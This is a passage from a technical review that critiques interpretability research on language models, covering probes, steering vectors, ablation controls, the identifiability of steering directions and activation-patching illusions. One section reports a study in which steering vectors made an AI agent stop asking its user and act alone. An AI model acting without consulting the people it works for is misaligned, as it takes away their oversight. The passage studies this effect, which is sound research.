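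One study compared the wording of 185 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, the wording could suggest a stronger claim than the method supported. This figure calls for some caution because a language model made the primary annotations, and the scheme automatically put words like "encodes" and "represents" in the strongest category, although many researchers use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from". With more lenient coding, the share fell to 47%. These percentages measure how often readers could misunderstand the claims, and are little evidence about whether the findings are right.

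A label can also be right for some activation strengths and wrong for others. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of Qwen3-1.7B that they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because of the texts that activated it most. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. At the highest steering strength, none did, although one would expect strengthening the feature to produce more disclaimers. At half that strength, the model sometimes wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher. In Gemma-2-2B, steering a similar feature replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we".

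Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that a feature's label describes an activation regime, meaning the behaviour found over one range of strengths, rather than what the direction does in general. Their evidence concerns autoencoder features, not vectors from preference pairs, and the case is rarer or harder to detect than it may sound. Most of the Qwen samples in the philosopher's voice were not fully coherent, and a search through 50 of that model's features found no other clear switch. Still, researchers also name a preference direction from its readings on ordinary text, which cover only the range of strengths that such text produces.

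### When reading is enough

A correlation can be useful without a causal link. A barometer predicts storms without causing them, and a clinic that wants to catch curt replies before patients see them needs only a reading that keeps predicting curtness. Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic school of interpretability that would judge methods by their success on well-chosen tasks and set aside the question of true mechanisms. They reply that success on a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail where it matters.

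The two views are closer than they look, because deliberately changing the data can rule out such explanations. Suppose a politeness direction comes from appointment messages in which the polite answers are longer. If it still predicts politeness in bank letters by other authors, where the curt letters are longer, then length, subject and author can't explain its success. Since each change could have made the prediction fail, success across several changes is evidence that the activations carry information about politeness, or about something so close to it that the difference won't matter to the clinic, though it doesn't show that the model uses the information.

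*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which internal features fed a linear probe and which fed the model's output. Ablating the features that fed only the probe flipped none of the model's outputs.

### Reading tests for a preference direction

Four tests cover most of the ways a reading can mislead. They take little compute and require no intervention on the model. The researcher should run them on pairs that were not used to choose the direction, its sign or the layer.

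- *Length-matched pairs.* Test the direction on pairs of nearly equal length, and separately on pairs where the chosen response is shorter. If the chosen response is longer in 80% of the original pairs, a direction that tracks only length scores 80% there, about 50% on matched pairs and 0% where the chosen response is shorter. The same test works for lists, jargon or any other confound that one can measure.

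- *New topics.* Hold out whole topics instead of random pairs, since a random split puts appointment messages on both sides. It also helps to change the writer, particularly when one language model wrote all the responses.

- *Text-only baselines.* Train a classifier on the words, length and punctuation of the responses, and another on the embeddings of an unrelated model. If they do as well as the direction, its accuracy tells us about the texts and very little about this model. The model may still represent the concept, but the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, for instance from cases where the model misjudges a response and the reading shares the mistake.

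- *Shuffled labels.* Swap "chosen" and "rejected" in a random half of the pairs, repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, and do this many times to see what scores arise by luck. For uncentred PCA, swapping leaves the component itself unchanged, so random directions are a better comparison. A stricter version keeps the confound. Put the longer response first in every pair, record whether annotators chose it, and shuffle these records among pairs with similar differences in length. The longer response then wins as often as before, but in random pairs, and a direction that clearly beats this control must be reading more than length.

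## What adding or removing the direction shows

A direction can pass all of these reading tests and still have no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers have to intervene by adding the direction, ablating it, or restoring it after removing the concept completely. Any of these interventions can change the output for reasons unrelated to the concept, or fail to change it even though the model has the concept, so the result means little without the right comparisons.

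### The utility experiments

Zou and colleagues tested the same directions by reading, steering and ablation, using a concept close to preference. Utility here means how pleasant a situation is for the person in it. The material was pairs of everyday scenarios that people had ranked, the same kind of data in which Freire and colleagues looked for wellbeing. From the activations of the 13B Llama-2 chat model, Zou and colleagues derived a direction in five ways:

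- logistic regression, a linear classifier trained on the labels;
- the mean difference between more and less pleasant scenarios;
- the first principal component of the activations, without labels;
- K-means, which sorts the activations into two clusters without labels and takes the direction from one cluster's centre to the other's;
- the activation for the word "Love" minus the activation for "Hate".

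To test reading, they classified new scenarios. To test steering, they cut 250 scenarios off midway and had the model continue each one for 40 tokens, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. They then checked whether a separate sentiment classifier rated the first continuation more positive than the second. To test ablation, they projected the direction out and measured how far accuracy fell.

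Logistic regression predicted utility most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing the direction it found changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. The mean difference performed best overall, and PCA and K-means also had clear effects in all three tests. The love–hate direction predicted utility well and steered the model effectively, but ablating it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy.

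The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activation. Suppose pleasantness raises only the first of two numbers in the activation, while the length of the text raises both equally. The most accurate classifier subtracts the second number from the first, because this cancels the effect of length. But adding that classifier's direction, (1, −1), to the activation also lowers the second number, which pleasantness doesn't do, so part of the change is unrelated to pleasantness. With thousands of dimensions and many such corrections, most of the change could be unrelated to the concept.

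The love–hate direction can control what the model writes without being necessary for how it judges scenarios. The model may judge them along other directions and still write more positively when steered along this one. The scoring method may also have contributed to the result, since a sentiment classifier can't easily distinguish a more pleasant event from the same event described in warmer words.

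### Controls

Adding almost any large vector to a model's activations changes what the model writes, so a researcher who adds v should also test random vectors of the same length. These are a lenient control, because activations hardly vary along most random directions. A stricter control is a vector computed from the same pairs with the labels shuffled, then scaled to the same length.

The researcher should try a range of strengths and both signs. Adding a politeness vector at low strength may do nothing, while adding it at high strength may produce nonsense that happens to score as polite. The direction is a better explanation of the effect if the effect grows with strength, reverses with the sign, and appears before the text deteriorates. One can measure that deterioration by how low a probability the unsteered model assigns to the steered text. Tests on unrelated tasks show whether the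 vector has other effects. A politeness vector, for instance, should not change how well the model does arithmetic.

Random directions are a weaker control for ablation. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length, so removing it changes very little. A fairer comparison is to remove other directions along which the activations vary as much as they do along v. Setting the component along v to zero can also disrupt the model, whatever v encodes. If that component is about 11 for polite texts and 9 for curt ones, zero is far outside its usual range. Replacing every value with the average, 10, removes the same information but stays within that range.

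Restoring a direction tests whether it is sufficient for a behavior such as politeness. The researcher removes everything that predicts politeness from a layer's activations, checks that a newly trained probe can no longer detect it, and then restores only the original values along v. If politeness returns, v carried enough of the information at that layer. As a control, the researcher restores values taken from other prompts chosen at random. If that works equally well, the model needed some normal value along v rather than the information about politeness. Zou and colleagues describe recovery experiments but did not include one in their utility tests.

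### Steering from a hundred preference pairs

La Cava and Tagarelli applied steering directly to preference data. They sampled 100 pairs from a mathematics dataset and 100 from a coding dataset, and took the mean difference for each dataset. They added the vector at one layer while five small models wrote answers. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

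| Model | GSM8K, unsteered | GSM8K, maths vector | HumanEval, unsteered | HumanEval, code vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 34 | 41 | 38 | 48 |
| Llama 3B | 62 | 70 | 60 | 67 |
| Llama 8B | 72 | 82 | 78 | 80 |
| Mistral 7B | 45 | 53 | 15 | 23 |
| OLMo 7B | 75 | 77 | 52 | 60 |

La Cava and Tagarelli report average relative gains of about 14% and 22% over the unsteered models, which is about seven percentage points in both cases. For example, Mistral's 53% improvement in coding is a rise from 15 to 23.

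The tests came from TinyBenchmarks, whose shortened benchmarks have about 100 questions each, so seven points is about seven questions. La Cava and Tagarelli used a grid search to choose the random sample of pairs, the token position, the layer and the strength separately for each model and task, and they don't mention using separate questions for the search. Suppose a useless vector changed the outcome of 20 questions in 100, with each change equally likely to help or hurt. The score would typically move by √20 ≈ 4.5 points, and the best of 20 such vectors would gain about 8 points on average. This may exaggerate the problem, since adding a random vector probably hurts more often than it helps. But the gains in all ten cases are less impressive because each case had its own search, and there are no results for random directions to compare them with.

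The steered models also beat models trained with DPO, by 10.4% on average on GSM8K. However, the DPO models were trained on only the same 100 pairs, for three passes at a learning rate of one millionth, so the training may hardly have changed them.

La Cava and Tagarelli choose among candidate vectors from different layers and token positions by selecting the mean difference r with the largest |r·μ⁺|, where μ⁺ is the average activation on chosen responses at r's layer. This favors long vectors that lie along μ⁺, but it doesn't measure how well r separates chosen from rejected responses. Rejected responses probably share most of μ⁺, since they are also worked solutions or programs. Because the rule uses the absolute value, it can also select a vector that points against μ⁺.

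They present |r·μ⁺| as a simpler way to find the longest projection of r onto μ⁺, but the length of that projection is |r·μ⁺|/‖μ⁺‖. The two measures rank candidates the same way within a layer but can rank them differently across layers, because ‖μ⁺‖ differs. If activations grow longer with depth, as they often do, the simpler version favours late layers. The final settings used layers between 72% and 88% of the way through the network.

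The method then scales r to the length of μ⁺ and, in the final settings, adds 0.2 to 0.8 times the result to the activation. If r pointed in the same direction as μ⁺, this would mostly lengthen the activation. Each later layer rescales its input, so the lengthening would barely change what those layers receive, but their own additions to the activation would make up a smaller share of the total. Adding μ⁺ itself at the same strength would therefore be a useful control.

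### Preference, correctness or format

The labels in these datasets mostly record correctness, so a vector built from them could make a model better at mathematics without representing anyone's preferences. It is also doubtful that the vector represents correctness, because La Cava and Tagarelli gave the model each solution without the question when they recorded the activations. The model could still detect an arithmetic error or broken code, but often it could not have determined whether the final answer was right.

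A change in answer format is a plausible alternative explanation. GSM8K scoring requires an exact match with the expected answer, so a vector that made the model set out its steps and finish with a clear number could raise the score without improving its reasoning. Scores on five unrelated tests were stable for most models. Llama 3B, which was steered most strongly in both tasks, lost the most, about 3.2% on average with the maths vector. But the stable scores don't rule out a change of format, because the five tests are multiple-choice and the layout of an answer matters much less in them.

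In Llama 8B, the code vector raised the mathematics score by four points and the coding score by only two. In OLMo, it raised the mathematics score by three points, one more than the maths vector did. If the code vector encoded a general habit, such as working step by step, that would explain these results. However, the differences are only a question or two, and the code vector lowered mathematics scores in the two smallest models.

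One of La Cava and Tagarelli's examples of improvement shows that a steered model can give a correct answer despite faulty reasoning. The task is to find what percentage of a patient's 30 teeth a dentist fixes if he drills 4 and caps 7 more than he drills. He fixes 4 + 11 = 15 teeth, or 50%. The steered model subtracted 4 and then 11 from 30, which gives the 15 teeth the dentist didn't touch, and called these the teeth he fixed. It still answered 50% because the number of untouched teeth happens to equal the number fixed.

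Two more sets of preference pairs could distinguish between the explanations. In the first, the rejected solution would match the chosen one except for one wrong number. In the second, both solutions would be correct, but only the chosen one would show its steps. If a vector derived from the second set raised scores as much as the original vector, "format" would be the better name for the original.

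La Cava and Tagarelli did not try ablation. They argue that chosen and rejected responses typically differ by only a few key tokens, so removing the direction between them would very likely disrupt the model. They also note that ablation usually applies to every layer, while addition changes only one. But a researcher can ablate at one layer too, and possible disruption is a reason to run the test. If ablation lowered mathematics scores without affecting other tasks, that would be good evidence that the model relies on the direction for mathematics. If scores fell on every task, the direction would carry something more general.

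Their argument also doesn't establish that there is a single shared direction. The angle between a chosen and a rejected activation is usually small, and they conclude from this that the differences mostly point the same way. Suppose the rejected activation is (10, 0) in two pairs, and the chosen one is (10, 1) in the first pair and (10, −1) in the second. Both angles are about 6°, but the two differences point in opposite directions.

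### When the differences disagree

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how closely difference vectors agree with one another. Braun used 36 sets of two-option questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether it would take $10 now over $100 in a week. For each set, Braun averaged the difference vectors from 250 pairs at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat and added the average while the model answered 500 new questions. Braun then measured how much the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour changed, using the gap between the two answers' scores before the model converts them to probabilities.

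Averaged over all the sets, steering moved the model in the intended direction, but on about a third of the questions it had the opposite effect. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

Steering was more reliable when the difference vectors had a high cosine with their mean. Differences that point in conflicting directions cancel when averaged, leaving a short mean that represents few of them well. In the most steerable sets, the difference vectors were on average about twice as long as their mean, and in the least steerable sets, more than four times as long. If all the vectors in a set had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. Variation in the vectors' length within a set didn't distinguish steerable from unsteerable sets.

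Steering also worked better when positive and negative examples overlapped less along the vector. Braun notes that even for the poorly steerable behaviours, the examples did not overlap along the direction from a linear discriminant. This is weak evidence about the behaviours, because Braun fitted the discriminant to the same 1,000 activations it separated, fewer than the space's 4,096 dimensions.

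Braun stresses that these are correlations, and another experiment in the thesis suggests that agreement alone doesn't make steering reliable. Putting an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour before each question made the differences agree much more, and ten pairs were then enough to produce nearly the same vector as 500. But none of the seven prompt designs was clearly better for steering, which still had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29% and 43% of questions. A likely reason is that pairs with the same instructions share the effect of the wording, a confound that increases agreement without adding information about the behaviour.

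If the right direction varies from prompt to prompt, a vector computed separately for each prompt should do better than a fixed one. Zou and colleagues found this on TruthfulQA. Adding a fixed honesty vector raised the 7B chat model's accuracy from 31.0% to 34.1%. Running each input with a truthful and an untruthful instruction, and adding the difference between the two activations, raised it to 47.9%. Just telling the model to be truthful didn't help. But the per-prompt vectors need more than three times the computation, and they also include any other differences the two instructions produce.

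### Traits, tasks and combinations

A vector named after a preference should also work outside the setting it came from. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested this with 36 writing-style preferences, including formal tone, emojis and rhyme. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer everyday questions under instructions to show or avoid each trait, then derived each vector from the mean difference between the two groups of answers. They chose the layer and strength that expressed the trait most strongly while a language-model judge still rated the text at least 75 out of 100 for coherence.

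Even under these favourable conditions, steering barely affected some traits. In both models, the ten most steerable traits included bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone and rhetorical questions, while the ten least steerable included rhyme, screenplay style and conditional expressions. Emojis worked very well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia only in Llama. Subbiah and colleagues observe that the traits that steer well tend to affect the whole text and to resemble the way models already write. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, but steering applies the vector equally at every token.

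They then used the same vectors and settings on 125 summarising tasks and 100 email tasks. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries. Addressing the reader as "you" and writing under headings transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became stronger. A different judge scored the new tasks on a different scale, so the size of these changes is uncertain. Still, a vector extracted from answers to everyday questions may partly represent how a trait appears in such answers.

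Combining vectors caused further losses. The table compares two of the methods tested for applying two traits at once, with all scores out of 100.

| Model | Method | Average trait score | Change from one trait alone | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Each vector at its own layer | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen | Mean of equal-length vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama | Each vector at its own layer | 53.0 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
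| Llama | Mean of equal-length vectors, layer 20 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

With four traits, most methods produced little or no expression of the requested style. This is partly because averaging four vectors gives each a quarter of the total strength, and Subbiah and colleagues didn't raise the strength as they added traits. Applying each vector at full strength avoids this dilution but makes the text incoherent. The results therefore show that a developer can't simply add a vector for each preference, but not that the traits share a representation.

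### Steering one concept and moving many

Specificity is easier to test when the relations between concepts have exact definitions, as they do in mathematics. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) built a vector for each of several mathematical concepts by averaging a model's activations on texts about that concept and subtracting the average over all concepts. These vectors have the same form as a mean difference, though they don't come from preference pairs. In the main experiment, two reasoning models with 7 and 32 billion parameters continued texts about one concept while Gangloff added or subtracted the vector of a broader concept that includes it. Steering strengths ranged from 0.005 to 2 times the typical length of an activation.

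Steering had an orderly effect only from 0.15 to 0.55 in the larger model and from about 0.3 to 0.55 in the smaller one. At 0.85 the text was degrading badly. At 1.3, subtracting a concept greatly raised its reading, along with the readings of most other concepts, and the samples that Gangloff inspected were incoherent. La Cava and Tagarelli measured strength in a similar unit and used final settings as high as 0.8. They also tested 1.0, where the harm from steering too strongly was most visible in all five models. Their models and layers differ from Gangloff's, but their results are a reason to check fluency at such strengths.

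Gangloff passed the steered texts back through the unsteered model and took readings for 136 concepts. Within the useful range, the steered concept typically ranked only 17th to 48th among those that moved. But when Gangloff inserted real sentences about a concept into unsteered texts as a calibration test, that concept's reading ranked only 44th to 86th, so some of the vectors' apparent lack of specificity comes from the readings rather than the steering.

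The same calibration revealed a larger problem with using readings to measure success. On prompts unrelated to the concepts, inserting one sentence about a concept, without naming it, moved the concept's reading by 0.15 standard deviations, and a language-model judge detected the new content. Steering moved the reading by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge detected no difference in at least 95% of comparisons. By the reading alone, steering would seem more effective than adding a sentence about the concept. Tests of steering therefore need an outcome measure that doesn't depend on v.

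The effects were larger in texts where the concept was already relevant. In the smaller model, adding the broader concept raised the frequency of its name from 0.51 to 0.73 per 100 words, and subtracting it lowered the frequency to 0.33. The judge also rated texts as less about the concept after subtraction, with a score of −0.18. Random directions scored −0.11, so this effect is largely what any push of that size produces.

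### What success and failure imply

Steering that succeeds against all of these controls shows that the direction can change the behaviour at the strengths and on the tasks tested, but not that the model uses the direction when nobody intervenes. Gangloff also computed, for each concept, the direction that most raises the probability of the concept's name. Adding this direction typically made the name the most strongly promoted token, but measuring activations along it detected the concept only weakly. A direction can therefore be very effective for steering because it acts on the choice of words, yet be a poor indicator of whether a text is about the concept.

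Ablation can provide stronger evidence of use. If removing v at one layer damages the behaviour more than removing comparable directions does, and leaves unrelated tasks intact, the model probably relied on something along v for that behaviour. It could still have relied on a confound such as format, so ablation doesn't establish which concept v encodes.

Failed interventions are harder to interpret. The style vectors for rhyme failed, although Subbiah and colleagues had built them from rhyming answers that the same models wrote when instructed to, keeping only those the judge accepted as rhyming. The models could evidently rhyme, but adding one fixed vector at every token was a poor way to make them do it. A failed ablation is also ambiguous, because a model may hold the same information in more than one direction, as Jiang's experiments showed.

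Gangloff's vectors also missed information that the model had. They did not reliably separate objects that were examples of a structure from objects that were not, such as abelian groups (those in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter) from other groups. They scored between 0.44 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a probe trained on statements about other structures scored about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger one at distinguishing true statements from near misses. A new mean difference, computed from questions about objects and read at the object's name, scored between 0.82 and 0.89 on such questions. The earlier vectors missed the information because of the texts, token position and baseline used to build them.

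A failed intervention is evidence against a particular direction, applied in a particular way. The evidence is stronger when projections onto the direction predict the concept in new data, when the researcher has tried several layers and strengths at which the text stays fluent, and when the outcome measure can detect small changes. Even then, the model may represent the concept along another direction, across several directions, or in some other form.

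## Why different vectors can produce the same behaviour

Even if a vector passes every control for steering, other vectors might have passed too. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that steering vectors generally aren't identifiable, because other vectors would have the same effects. Taking the mean difference of a set of pairs gives exactly one vector, but the model's behaviour under steering may be no better evidence for that vector than for others.

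### The proof

Let h be the activation at some layer and o(h) the list of scores the model gives to possible next tokens. When α is small,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J is a matrix of sensitivities. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in token i's score per unit change in the activation's j-th number. Now suppose some nonzero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0. The set of all such vectors is the null space of J. For any number β,

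J(v + βv₀) = Jv + βJv₀ = Jv

so v + βv₀ changes the scores exactly as v does. There are infinitely many choices of β, and unless v is itself a multiple of v₀, they give vectors that point in different directions.

For example, suppose the activation has three numbers, the vocabulary has two tokens, and the rows of J are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Adding v₀ = (1, 1, −1) to the activation then changes neither token's score. Adding v = (2, 0, 0) raises the first token's score by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. Subtracting 2v₀ from v gives v′ = (0, −2, 2), which has the same effect on the scores as v but is perpendicular to it. The two vectors also give different results when used as monitors, since the dot product with the activation (1, 1, 0) is 2 for v and −2 for v′.

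If we remove the part of each vector that lies along v₀, we get the same vector, (4/3, −2/3, 2/3), which is the shortest one with this effect. Under the proof's assumptions, every equivalent vector is this effective part plus a part that has no effect. Someone who knew J could therefore identify the effective part, but which vector is shortest depends on how they measure length, and Yao and colleagues found that papers seldom state this choice.

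Venkatesh and Kurapath add an argument that doesn't need the linear approximation. If we multiply every activation by an invertible matrix A and change the next layer's weights to undo it, the new model behaves like the old one, and steering it with Av has the same effect as steering the old one with v. But the two models have different weights, so nobody can use this argument to find a second vector for a model whose weights are fixed, as Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge.

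### Does the matrix have a null space?

J typically has about 50,000 rows, one per token in the vocabulary, and 4,000 columns, one per number in the activation. It may therefore have no null space, because all 4,000 columns can be independent. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that J's effective rank is much lower because the output responds strongly to only some directions. They illustrate this with a rank of about 3,100 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but they did not measure it. Effective rank also ignores directions with very small but nonzero effects. Two vectors that differ along such a direction would be hard to tell apart in practice, which is a weaker result than the one in the proof.

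J also changes with the prompt, because it describes sensitivity around a particular activation. Suppose a token's score were z₁ + z₂², where z₁ and z₂ are two numbers in the activation. When z₂ = 0, the score's sensitivity to z₂ is zero, so raising z₂ by 0.1 adds only 0.01. But raising it by 3 adds 9, and on a prompt where z₂ is already 1, raising it by 0.1 adds 0.21. Identifiability is defined over every prompt and every steering strength, so an inert addition has to lie in the null space of J for every prompt and stay inert when the steering is strong. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the prompts share a null space when they argue that more prompts don't help.

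The proof also applies only to steering at a single layer. A direction that has no effect when added at layer 12 may have an effect when added at layer 16.

### The experiment with perpendicular vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested formality, politeness and humour in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each trait, they computed v as the mean difference over 50 pairs of contrasting instructions, such as a request for a professional email and one for a text to a friend. They sampled up to ten random directions v⊥ perpendicular to v, and generated ten answers to each of 100 new prompts with v and with v + v⊥. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 using a formula based on marker words, sentence length and style.

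The scores under v and v + v⊥ differed on average by 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama, both below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, another version of the work, reports that perpendicular perturbations achieved 95–100% of the original steering effect.

The comparison between v and v + v⊥ can't show that different directions work equally well, because the second vector contains the first. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions will rarely affect politeness much, so adding one should make little difference even if v is the only direction that makes the model polite. The added vector may also have been small, because Venkatesh and Kurapath chose its size to keep the sum about as long as v, and adding a perpendicular vector always increases the length. If the sum is at most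 5% longer than v, the added vector is at most a third of v's length, and the sum has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with v.

Another test used v⊥ alone, and the figure of 95–100% matches this test. In Qwen, the median score under v⊥ was within 1% of the score under the extracted vector v. This result doesn't fit the proof, which implies that a vector in the null space has no effect by itself, so steering with it should give the same text as not steering. And if random directions produced as much politeness as v, v would have failed the random-direction control.

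More likely, neither vector changed the score much. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe differences of up to about 0.023 in formality as less than 2.5%, which implies scores of around 0.9 out of 1. The steering strengths they compared also include zero. If unsteered answers already score 0.9, answers steered with any vector that barely changes the text will score nearly as well as those steered with v.

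A test on the token scores has a similar problem. Adding v⊥ to v changed the scores 0.49 to 0.90 times as much as replacing v with a random vector did, and Venkatesh and Kurapath take ratios below 1 as evidence of equivalence. But replacing v means removing it and adding a random vector, which is a change √2 times as long as adding v⊥. If the model were equally sensitive to all these directions, we would expect a ratio of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, and the six reported ratios average 0.70. Adding v⊥ also changes the scores, so v⊥ isn't in the null space.

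In a further test with other topics and genres, the 24 differences between v and v + v⊥ ranged from 0.21 to 0.63 standard deviations, all above the 0.2 threshold that Venkatesh and Kurapath had set for equivalence. These results don't refute the proof. A better experiment would first check that v raises politeness well above its unsteered level, and then look for a vector perpendicular to v that raises it as much as v does when random vectors don't.

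### Conditions for recovering a unique vector

*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* names four assumptions under which researchers could recover a unique vector, and the detailed proofs by Venkatesh and Kurapath attach strong conditions to each:

- *Statistical independence.* If traits vary independently and at most one follows a normal distribution, independent component analysis can recover their directions, up to order and scale. But formal texts also tend to be polite, so these two traits probably aren't independent.
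- *Sparsity.* If the true vector has few nonzero numbers, and J doesn't nearly cancel any such vector, a search for the sparsest solution will find it. However, the count of nonzero numbers depends on the coordinates, and no single number in the residual stream is special.
- *Several environments.* Formality may go with jargon in academic texts and with precise wording in legal ones. A method that keeps only what is stable across such settings can discard those confounds, but without further assumptions it recovers the traits only up to an invertible transformation.
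- *Consistency across layers.* A vector found at one layer should turn into the vector found at the next when the model processes it. This rules out some candidates without guaranteeing a single one.

Independence and stability across environments rely on information about how activations vary on ordinary text, which behaviour under steering doesn't provide. Venkatesh and Kurapath have not tested whether any of the four works in a language model.

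### Five vectors and one habit

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) found distinct vectors with similar effects while trying to control five traits of an AI agent separately: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference to the user. For each trait, Yap trained a linear probe on sparse-autoencoder features from contrasting prompts, then converted the probe's weights into a steering vector for the model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B.

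The agent worked through 50 scenarios in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user. Adding the autonomy vector at twice its length reduced these questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The table gives the effects of all five vectors at that strength, in standard deviations.

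| Vector | Effect on its own trait | Effect on acting without asking the user |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | 1.29 |
| Risk calibration | 0.40 | 1.29 |
| Deference | −0.52 | 0.52 |

All five steering vectors made the agent less likely to ask the user, including the deference vector, which should have had the opposite effect. Yet the vectors were nearly perpendicular: no pair had a cosine similarity above 0.086. Yap concludes that several distinct perturbations produce the same general disposition to act rather than ask.

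The measurements exaggerate how similar the vectors' effects are. Yap counted a run as autonomous if the agent never asked the user and as deferential if it did, so one score is always the reverse of the other. An agent that did nothing also counted as autonomous. This matters most for the persistence and risk-calibration vectors, which mainly suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions. None of the 35 steered conditions used a random vector, so strong steering in many other directions might also make the agent ask fewer questions.

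The cosines are also hard to interpret because the vectors come from four different layers. Only the tool-use and risk vectors come from the same layer, and their cosine is −0.065. Low cosines also don't rule out a shared component. If two vectors each had a quarter of their length along the same direction and were otherwise perpendicular, their cosine would be only 0.06. When the vectors are scaled to two or three times their length, even that component could be enough to change whether the agent asks.

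The vectors also had different effects on which tools the agent called. With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code and 44% searched the web. With the tool-use vector scaled to three times its length, 88% were web searches. The proof's definition of equivalence requires identical outputs, so these vectors don't meet it. They look equivalent only when the measure is whether the agent asks the user, and more vectors will seem interchangeable under a coarser measure.

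### A pathway the model doesn't normally use

An intervention can also produce the right behaviour by a route that plays no part in the model's ordinary computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen in activation patching, where a researcher runs a model on one input but replaces part of its activation with the value from another. Patching along a direction v of length one, from input A into input B, gives

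h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

This can change the output only if the activation's component along v differs between the two inputs and changes along v can affect the output. The illusion arises when v combines two unrelated directions, each supplying one of these properties.

One example is a network that turns a number x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x), then adds twice the second number to the third, so its output is x. The first hidden number is disconnected because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero. The third passes x to the output.

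The vector v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected and dormant directions. When we patch along v from x = 5 into x = 1, the readings along v differ by 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1). The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as though its input had been 5, although the patch didn't change the third number, which normally carries the input.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model uses the order of the names and found no significant role for the feed-forward block in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained a direction in that block's hidden activations that shifted the scores towards "John". Replacing only the activations' component along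 this direction with its value from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order reduced the correct name's lead in score by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole block increased the lead by 8%.

At least three quarters of the block's hidden dimensions have no effect on its output. The direction Makelov and colleagues tested there reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output. That part had no effect alone, but it differed between inputs, and this difference activated the rest of the direction. A direction trained in the residual stream reduced the lead by 140.7%, so the wrong name came out ahead on average, and a similar test lowered this only to 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

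### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Activations vary in whatever directions the inputs produce, and there is no reason to expect those directions to avoid the null space of the next computation. They argue that the test would also reject directions that everyone accepts. In the small network, the third hidden number clearly carries the signal, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a null part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with only the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full effect.

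That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If we scale it to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. The same is true of the supposedly illusory direction, because the output of a single-output network depends on only one direction. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't separate the two directions in this example, but not for the reason they give. The result for GPT-2 doesn't share this weakness, since the block there outputs 768 numbers.

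Wu and colleagues also doubt that the GPT-2 result is large enough to need explaining. The patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and a fall in the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, because several components contribute to the answer and three such shifts together would change it. Makelov and colleagues also ran an experiment on recalling facts, in which they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably say that this training may produce a direction that only returns one answer.

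The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues also found the information about name order mainly in the residual stream after layer 8, with hardly any in the feed-forward block. They would treat a confirmed case as a discovery about the network's latent structure. But whether the route is active on ordinary inputs matters for the claim that a model uses a direction.

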